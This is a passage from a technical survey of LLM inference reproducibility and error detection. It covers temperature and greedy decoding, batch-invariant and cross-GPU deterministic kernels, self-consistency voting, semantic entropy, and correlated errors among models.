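In the earlier example of the two years, a model that gives the right year a probability of 40% is right four times in ten at a temperature of 1 and never at a temperature of 0. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more accurate on questions where the right answer is already the most probable one, and less accurate on the rest.

Greedy decoding can be reliable even when the right answer has less than half of the probability. If the right answer has 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, greedy decoding always picks the right one. Lowering the temperature therefore works well when the right answer is the most probable and the errors are spread over many alternatives, but badly when a popular misconception is more probable than the right answer.

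Over a whole test, the gains and losses can cancel out. The next table describes an imaginary test where each question has one right answer and one wrong answer. The right answer has a probability of 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one try | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs give the same answer | 52% | 57% | 100% |
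| All four tries right (pass^4) | 8% | 12% | 50% |
| At least one of four tries right (pass@4) | 92% | 88% | 50% |

The model becomes perfectly consistent without becoming any more accurate. The consistency helps a customer-service agent but not a programmer who can choose among several candidate programs. In real tests, however, gains and losses in accuracy seldom cancel exactly. A strong model assigns the right answer the highest probability on most questions, so its average score may well rise.

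Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but in longer responses these choices need not produce the most probable final answer. Suppose a reasoning model starts a problem with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time. Method B always gives the right answer, while method A gives it 40% of the time and otherwise leads to one particular mistake. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 67% of the time. With greedy decoding, it always starts with method A and then makes the mistake.

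### Why zero is a poor setting for many tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to make a test score less noisy. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Here n is the number of questions and x is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, so Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second part, E(σ²), is the average variance from sampling the answers. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides this part by K.

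In his first example, the questions are true or false and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the sampling variance disappears, but every x becomes either 0 or 1, and Var(x) rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating the questions.

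With 100 questions, for instance, the standard error of one run is 5 percentage points at a temperature of either 0 or 1. Asking each question four times at a temperature of 1 lowers it to 3.5 points, and many more repeats would bring it close to 2.9. At 0, repeats leave it at 5 because the model gives the same answers each time.

The expected score in that example is 50% at both temperatures. In Miller's second example, the expected score changes with temperature. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 2/3 at a temperature of 1. Three quarters of the questions have an x above one half, so the expected score at a temperature of zero is 3/4. The model appears to improve by about 8 points, although only the temperature has changed. Var(x) also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

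If the answer is a single token and the tester can see the model's probabilities, scoring the model by the probability of the correct token is better than sampling at either temperature. That probability is the model's expected score on the question, so using it removes the sampling variance completely. This doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning first. In that case, Miller recommends repeated sampling.

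His warning applies to people who want to estimate a model's general ability from a sample of questions. He makes an exception for a company that runs its product at temperature zero and wants to know how that product behaves. Rerunning the same questions at temperature zero will give nearly the same score, but that score is no better as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

### Measurements at two temperatures

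In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each of 125 prompts 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The study used GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and Llama 3.1 8B on a single local GPU. The prompts included requests for advice on starting a vegetable garden and for a haiku about rain.

| | GPT-4o mini, T = 0.7 | GPT-4o mini, T = 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0 |
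|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts divided by runs | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Word overlap between two answers | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text, though two answers to the same prompt still shared about half their words. At zero, GPT-4o mini produced roughly five to seven different texts per prompt and Llama two or three. These counts don't show how often the output differs. Seven texts in 30 runs could be 24 identical answers and six that each appeared once, or seven versions that each appeared about four times. GPT-4o mini's score of 0.24, the number of different texts divided by the number of runs, therefore can't establish Nicholson's claim that its output differs about a quarter of the time. The score also never reaches zero, since a model that always repeated itself would score 1/20 or 1/30.

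Llama's text still varied when the model handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, so server load cannot explain the variation. Prefix caching is a possible cause, but the study did not investigate why the text varied.

Small changes to the prompt affected consistency more than repeating the same prompt did. When Nicholson used synonyms or rephrased the prompts at a temperature of zero, the first measure rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. People who ask a question again rarely use the same words, so even if a temperature of zero made output fully repeatable, they would get less consistent answers than tests with identical prompts suggest.

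Temperature may affect comparisons between models less than it affects individual answers. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of defensible decisions and scored the cultural values their choices reflected. They also tested 11 of the models at a second temperature. The models' ranking stayed stable across temperatures, as it did across languages, topics and roles, even though scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale as conditions changed.

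Neither study measured accuracy. Nicholson scored only the wording, and *GYROval* has no right answers by design. By the arithmetic above, the effect of temperature on accuracy should differ between models and tests, so a result from one benchmark would not establish the effect in general.

Users of some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can no longer set the temperature. Where the setting exists, lowering it to zero does not guarantee repeatable output. Didenko and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

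### Sums that always run in the same order

Rounding errors change when the order of addition changes, and on a shared server the order depends on how many requests the GPU is processing. Thinking Machines Lab removed that dependence by rewriting the GPU programs for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which add numbers together. Most steps in a model process each number separately and needed no change.

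Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The lab worked on a common version called RMSNorm, which computes

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of x²)

where the weights wᵢ come from training and the mean runs over the whole list. In a small batch, a standard program may split the sum for one list among several cores. The batch-invariant program always leaves a list with one core. Some cores then sit idle in small batches, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

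In matrix multiplication, each core computes a rectangular tile of the result. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU. A standard library therefore splits the sums inside each tile among several cores. For small batches, it may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add numbers in a different order. The lab's program uses one tile size and one instruction for every multiplication.

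The lab put the loss of speed at about 20% relative to NVIDIA's own library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the same program on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B and found a much larger loss. The lab's program peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one, a drop of 63%. They attribute the gap to the splitting of sums and to newer hardware features that the lab's program doesn't use.

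Attention is the hardest of these operations to fix. For each token, it adds up contributions from the earlier tokens in blocks, and the server may have already stored some of those tokens. Suppose a block holds 32 tokens, 80 tokens are stored and 48 are new. A program that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, they fill four blocks. The lab's version moves the new tokens into storage before adding up the contributions, so the tokens are always divided into blocks in the same way.

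Long texts need a further change, because adding everything up on one core would take too long. A standard program might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, basing the number of parts on how much work the GPU has. The lab fixed the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens are always divided into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

These changes made the lab's thousand answers about Richard Feynman identical but slowed the server down. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds by default to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. A version with a better attention program took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default, though the lab had put little work into speed.

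Once the scores are exactly repeatable, sampled answers can be too, at any temperature. SGLang, as Gond and colleagues describe it, adds a random-looking number to each token's score and computes that number from the seed. In mathematical terms, it picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

and uᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Choosing this way gives every token exactly its softmax probability. The same request with the same seed produces the same text, while a new seed gives a fresh sample. A developer who wants repeatable answers therefore doesn't have to accept greedy decoding and its effects on accuracy.

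### Keeping the fast programs and fixing the batch

Both vLLM and SGLang offer batch-invariant programs as an option. Gond and colleagues found that the option reduced SGLang's throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second, by 24% to 36% across eight workloads. The option also slows down requests that don't need repeatable answers. In one test, ten ordinary requests produced a total of 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer instead, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and the total fell to 415.

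Several newer systems avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the shape of the batch the same, which lets them use the fast standard programs. Most of these programs treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result changes only when the shape of the batch changes.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, letting the batch shape vary, then recomputes them all at once in a batch of fixed shape. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored calculations with the recomputed ones, since small differences there could affect later tokens. The second pass takes little time because a GPU can process known text in parallel. Every pass yields at least one final token, so generation always advances.

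LLM-42 had to generate 7% more tokens to replace discarded ones when it checked 32 tokens at a time, and 46% more when it checked 256, because a mismatch forces it to discard every token after it. But checking short stretches uses the GPU inefficiently, so the system checks stretches from several requests together. The check only compares each token with its recomputed version, so it can't detect whether a statement is false.

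*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CoRun, that fixes the batch size in advance. It processes each prompt alone, so that no other request can affect the calculation. It then generates all the answers in a fixed batch of 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19 milliseconds with the standard programs, 33 with CoRun and 88 with batch-invariant programs.

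The dummy tokens make CoRun a poor choice for a server with few requests. When Zhao and colleagues ran a single request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant programs once the batch had more than 64 places. They designed it for large jobs, such as running benchmarks, that fill most of the places.

CoRun provably gives the same text regardless of the other requests, provided that the GPU programs behave as described. The supporting experiment used only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens per answer. Comparing only the text would be a weak test at that length, since the Feynman answers matched for 102 tokens before they split. But the experiment also compared the log probability of every chosen token, which can reveal a rounding change long before it affects the text, and found no difference.

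*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) lets several prompts share a batch but protects the requests that need repeatable answers. In one version, every prompt gets a row of fixed width, and the protected prompt always keeps the same row. In the other, all the prompts form a single long line with the protected one at the end. If the line has 384 places, the protected prompt takes up 192, its companion takes up 180, and 12 dummy tokens fill the gap. A shorter companion would only require more dummy tokens.

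Their tests also revealed an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the programs that normally run a model always repeat exactly if the batch is the same. On an H100, one of NVIDIA's newer GPUs, the same prompt alone in its batch sometimes produced different texts. The cause was the default attention program in one of NVIDIA's libraries, and the differences disappeared when the researchers switched it off. In one case, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token. That is the smallest step BF16 can represent at that size, but it reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Anyone who needs exact repetition therefore has to test each component rather than rely on the general rule.

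### Getting the same answer from a different GPU

All of these methods assume that the hardware stays the same. But a company may run one model on several generations of GPU, and a researcher who repeats someone else's experiment will often have a different GPU.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast calculates in FP32 to reduce rounding errors, instead of fixing the order of addition. Across different GPUs and batch sizes, fewer than 3.4% of its answers to a set of maths problems differed in wording. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full FP32 takes twice as long to run as BF16, but Zhu and colleagues measured LayerCast as taking 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token. The fast matrix units in modern GPUs take 16-bit inputs, so FP32 calculations have to use slower parts of the chip.

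Zhu and colleagues' system, HEAL, keeps using the fast units by splitting a precise number into two 16-bit ones. Similarly, a machine that can hold only three significant decimal digits could store 1.2345 as 1.23 and 0.0045. HEAL multiplies each part separately and adds the results, which recovers most of what rounding would have lost. For attention, it stores numbers as 16-bit integers, which use the available bits better than BF16 or FP16, and splits them in the same way when it needs them.

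*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproFuse, which makes different GPUs carry out the same operations in the same order. It covers the model's linear layers, the multiplications by learned weights that make up most of the arithmetic. It avoids the fast matrix units because NVIDIA does not specify how they round and they differ between GPU generations. It also avoids autotuning, in which software tries several ways of dividing up a sum and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran the same autotuning search on three types of GPU, it picked the same method for only three of nine matrix shapes.

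They then gave three models four sets of questions on all three types of GPU. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of the questions in each set produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, one answer differed in wording but reached the same result, and they traced the difference to the attention program, which ReproFuse does not control.

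These systems reflect different views of how much precision is enough. Zhu and colleagues argue that exact agreement is unnecessary because errors below a certain threshold don't change the answer. Cooper and colleagues examined the gap between the two highest scores in 2.6 million token choices and found no such threshold. About 1% of the gaps were smaller than 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was smaller than 0.001. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore makes changes about ten times rarer but does not eliminate them.

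Their figures allow a rough estimate for a whole answer. The chance that a gap is smaller than a small amount d is about 0.1 × d, and half of the shifts go in the harmless direction. Changing the GPU typically shifts the gap by 0.063 in BF16, which gives a 0.3% chance of a different token at each step and a 96% chance of at least one in 1,000 tokens. With LayerCast, the typical shift is about 0.00002, and the chance over 1,000 tokens is roughly 0.1%.

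HEAL's results also fit this pattern, since a small share of its answers still changed. One change in a thousand is probably acceptable for a company that answers routine questions, but it might not be for a court or regulator that wants an exact replay.

| System | How it works | What stays the same | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in FP32 | Most texts, across GPUs and batch sizes, without a strict guarantee | 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16; 34% less memory than full FP32 |
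| HEAL | Splits precise numbers into pairs of 16-bit ones | All but 0.06% to 0.10% of final answers, compared with FP32 | 70% to 120% more time per token than BF16 |
| ReproFuse | Fixes every operation in the linear layers | Every bit of the linear layers' output on three types of NVIDIA GPU; attention is not covered | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| LLM-42 | Recomputes tokens in a fixed shape and discards mismatches | The text of selected requests, on the same type of GPU | 2% less throughput with one repeatable request in 11 |
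| CoRun | Reads prompts one at a time and writes answers in a batch of fixed size | The text for a given prompt and seed, on the same hardware and software | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant vLLM, but usually less than default vLLM |
| BlockLock | Fixes the protected request's place in the batch | Every bit of the protected request's scores, with the same hardware, software and batch size | 0.5% to 0.8% more time than ordinary batching in PyTorch |

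The overheads in the last column are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. BlockLock's figure, which looks especially low, is relative to a simple form of batching. Servers such as vLLM use a faster form that adds and removes requests between tokens, and a fixed arrangement might add more overhead there.

### Who needs the same answer twice

Programmers probably gain the most from repeatable computation. Some software faults appear only when a request shares a batch with certain others, and they are very hard to find if the test gives a different result each time. Automatic tests are also harder to interpret, because a changed answer may come from the latest edit to the program or from rounding. An agent's actions can also change. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a call to a software function, and changing the batch shape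 altered the call in two of them.

Exact repetition helps researchers compare methods whose scores differ by only a point or two. It also helps with reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another calculates their probabilities to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the second is in effect training on answers from a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this caused the model's reward to collapse partway through training. Making the two programs calculate exactly the same probabilities prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

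An auditor can read a saved conversation to see the answer a customer received from a model. With a repeatable system, the auditor can also change one detail, such as the customer's age, and see whether the answer changes. On an ordinary server, the auditor would have to run both versions many times to rule out chance.

Exact repeatability requires the whole input to match, including text the prompt format adds automatically. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the new date changed the prompts, and up to 38% of the answers differed in a way that looked like a hardware problem. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

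Most chatbot users would notice little benefit from exactly repeatable computation. They phrase questions in their own way, often in the middle of a conversation, so the server seldom receives exactly the same input twice. And if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a repeatable server with greedy decoding will return that answer every time. Cooper and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored the same with LayerCast as with ReproFuse on two sets of maths problems, 93.9% on one and 87.2% on the other. Zhu and colleagues likewise treat accuracy and reproducibility as separate.

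Exact repetition can hide a model's uncertainty. A user who asks twice and gets the same answer may conclude that the model is sure of it, but a repeatable server would return the same answer even if the model had given the two leading answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. If developers keep the arithmetic repeatable and change the seed, they can see how much the answers vary and still replay any one of them exactly.

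## Trials of asking several times and comparing the answers

When sampling is on, asking a model the same question repeatedly gives a rough picture of how it divides its probability among the possible answers. Developers can return the most common answer, or treat disagreement as a warning that the model may be wrong. Some also ask several different models, hoping they will make different mistakes.

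### Voting over several answers

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the standard form of voting. A program samples many chains of reasoning, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. Giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability did not help.

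Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent tries. If each try has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each try has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 32%. With 25 tries, the two figures become 85% and 15%. Voting therefore removes errors that vary between tries when the right answer is the most probable one, but makes the error more likely when a wrong answer is the most probable.

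As with greedy decoding, voting can select the right answer even when its probability is below half, if the wrong answers differ from one another. In the earlier example of one right answer at 40% and six wrong ones at 10% each, a vote over five tries is right about 60% of the time if the program breaks ties at random. Wang and colleagues expected wrong chains of reasoning to differ from one another because there are many ways to make a mistake.

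Voting resembles a lower temperature, but it acts on the final answer rather than on each token. In the earlier example of a model that can start a problem with method A or method B, greedy decoding always makes the same mistake, although a sampled answer is right 67% of the time. A vote over five samples would be right about 80% of the time. But voting only works where a program can count matching answers, so it suits a maths problem better than an essay.

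### Results with newer models

Voting can correct fewer errors in a model that is already right on nearly every try. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH500, where it scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. On questions that require facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, or one more right answer per 250 questions.

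Loo also argues that extra samples can harm performance on easy problems, because Flash-Lite's score on MATH500 fell beyond 15 samples. The evidence is thin because the drop was small and a second model, rather than a vote-counting program, chose the final answers and may have caused the errors. A much larger experiment in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that voting harmed results on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right.

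The harm from voting is clearer on harder questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, 64 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions, yet the average score rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the chance on 66% of the questions, and the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%.

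These results are compatible because the losses were mostly small and a few of the gains were very large. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right on 10% of tries, but it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points on one the model gets right on 40% of tries, if the wrong answers vary widely. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, and for those questions a user is better off with a single sample.

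Althoubi tested how reasoning affects voting by running Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Both versions used the same weights, so differences in training could not explain the results. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If three of four wrong answers are the same and the fourth differs, C is 6/12, or 0.5.

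On MATH500, the average for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without, and the average for the 32-billion-parameter model was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. The pattern held when Althoubi used only questions that each version got wrong at least twice.

Wrong answers that match are harder to outvote, but reasoning produced fewer wrong answers. On average, the share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models on MATH500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Both gains were about a quarter of the improvement still possible. The smaller gain for reasoning models therefore mostly reflects their higher starting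 scores.

Counting the votes differently does not seem to recover the rest. Althoubi tried seven methods that gave more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat an ordinary vote. The weighted and ordinary votes almost always produced the same answer, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right only 56% of the time. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the answers a method corrects separately from those it spoils, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

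### Measuring disagreement in meaning

When answers are a sentence or a paragraph long, a program cannot simply count matching texts, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* the next year. They calculate it in three steps.

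First, the model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. Second, another program groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Third, the method calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's token probabilities are available, the method uses them to estimate p(c). Otherwise it uses the share of the answers in each group, which worked about as well.

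If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

in units called nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all of them are wrong.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.691, because harmless changes in phrasing also raised it. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state averaged 0.687.

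Checking longer texts this way takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were not widely known, and split the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the method compared these answers with the original claim. Overall, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it several alternative answers. However, the check with alternative answers did slightly better once the system had withheld the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

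Semantic entropy is meant to detect only confabulations, the arbitrary errors described earlier. Farquhar said in the announcement from the University of Oxford (2024) that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on science questions with Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.88 at detecting varying errors and 0.46 at detecting repeatable ones. A score near or below 0.5 is almost inevitable for repeatable errors, because answers that all have the same meaning should have an entropy close to zero, while right answers often vary a little. In their tests, varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but repeatable ones were not. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

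High agreement can be weak evidence of correctness even when the answers are not all identical. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, the largest model's answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Students collected the data with their own prompts, but a smaller test with one prompt and a fixed model version showed a similar pattern.

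Disagreement among a model's answers is a more useful warning when the answers vary enough. In Althoubi's experiment, the entropy of eight final answers scored between 0.83 and 0.88 for all eight models. The five tests included many mathematics problems without answer options, where wrong answers can vary more.

### Cheaper and stronger detectors

Later methods try to avoid the extra samples or use more information from them. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, a follow-up from the Oxford group. A probe is a small classifier that estimates the entropy from the model's internal state, so it does not need ten answers each time. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also proposes a detector that needs less computation, but describes multi-sample methods as the state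 of the art on several benchmarks.

Kernel language entropy replaces the strict grouping by meaning with a score for how closely the answers are related. This could help with "1998" and "1 October 1998", which the original method treated as a disagreement. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several such scores in one statistical test.

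*BEACON* (2026) combines 31 measures, including semantic entropy, the consistency of the reasoning and the stability of answers across rephrasings of the question. Its best run had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Farquhar and colleagues reported a much higher 0.790 for semantic entropy. Scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of models and questions, and a detector's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

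Post-training may also weaken these methods. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain, and proposes further training to make their answers more diverse. This could reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's usual answers, but not a misconception to which the model assigns almost all its probability.

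Asking about the opposite claim can expose some errors that repeating a question misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. Exactly one claim in each pair was true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be detected without an answer key. Among the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers, 30% to 78% also came with this contradiction, depending on the comparison. The check cannot detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

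### Whether different models make different mistakes

A panel of models could outvote one model's misconception if the models made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors are independent, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

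Some of this agreement comes from the tests. Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so models that err should tend to choose those. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and the key would mark it wrong.

When models share errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

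*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how much independent information a panel provides. If k models have an average error correlation of φ between pairs, the effective number of votes is about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors have an effective number of independent models of 9/4.13, or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item.

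*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A vote among the models' answers cannot score above 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On 330 problems from MATH500, β was 5.2%. That estimate may be too high, since Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH500 problems on one try. Chen's program accepted only answers in the expected form, so it may have counted some correct answers as shared failures.

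Chen also formed every possible trio from a smaller group of 15 models. On average, a simple vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier mix, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Combining different models helped mainly when they were about equally accurate. In those trios, a vote among the three models beat a vote over three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

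Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that explains why the choice of models often matters less than their accuracy. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both error rates are 20%. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the shared error rate to 6.8%.

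Their measurements on 15 open models are consistent with this. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

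Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeatable error. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong and allowed only a few possible answers. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the larger Llama model got right. A second model may therefore answer differently on many of the questions that the first gets wrong, even though the two often give the same answer when both are wrong.

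### How shared training data can weaken a panel

The popular misconception in the earlier example outnumbers its correction by twenty to one, so any model that fits the text closely gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.95. A majority vote among five such models would be wrong 99.9% of the time, even if each company trained its model separately and drew its answer independently. Adding more models with the same skew would raise that percentage.

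Invented software names offer some evidence that different models' errors can have a common cause, because two models are unlikely to invent the same long name by chance. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the invented modules for the programming language Rust came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented code elements. The paper suggests that gaps in the pretraining data led different models to the same confusions.

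*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found less overlap between the package names that newer models invented. In an average pair, 22% of the names invented by either model were invented by both. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. The overlap could come from shared training text or from similar naming conventions, and the study could not distinguish between the two.

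Searches of training text link some errors to the data more directly. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that, in one case, about 72% of the package names a model invented appeared somewhere in pretraining corpora. But when models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names seldom appeared in the same document. Some false answers therefore have a source in the training text, while others seem to be the model's own combinations.

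High correlations between models' forecasting errors are weaker evidence of shared bias than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar designs as possible reasons. However, it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If nobody could have foreseen an event, all the forecasts will miss in the same direction, whatever data the models were trained on.

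None of these studies trained similar models on separate corpora and compared their errors, which would be the most direct test. Without that test, shared training text is a plausible cause of shared errors, but nobody knows how much of the correlation it explains.

### The cost of extra answers

Ten answers use about ten times as many output tokens as one, and the total grows quickly with reasoning models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Loo's 15 samples used about 15 times the tokens and fixed fewer than two answers in a hundred. The samples can run at the same time, so the user may not have to wait much longer.

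Semantic entropy also has to compare the answers' meanings, by checking each new answer against one example from every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers with the same meaning need 18 checks, and ten with different meanings need up to 90. A much smaller model can run these checks. Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* paper, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. It is reasonable for a medical question, but harder to justify for every chatbot message.

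Loo cites a 2023 method that stops sampling once the answers agree. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Such a method saves the most samples on questions the model reliably gets right. It also stops early when the model repeats the same error, because those answers agree from the start.

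## Trials of outside checks and of letting the model decline

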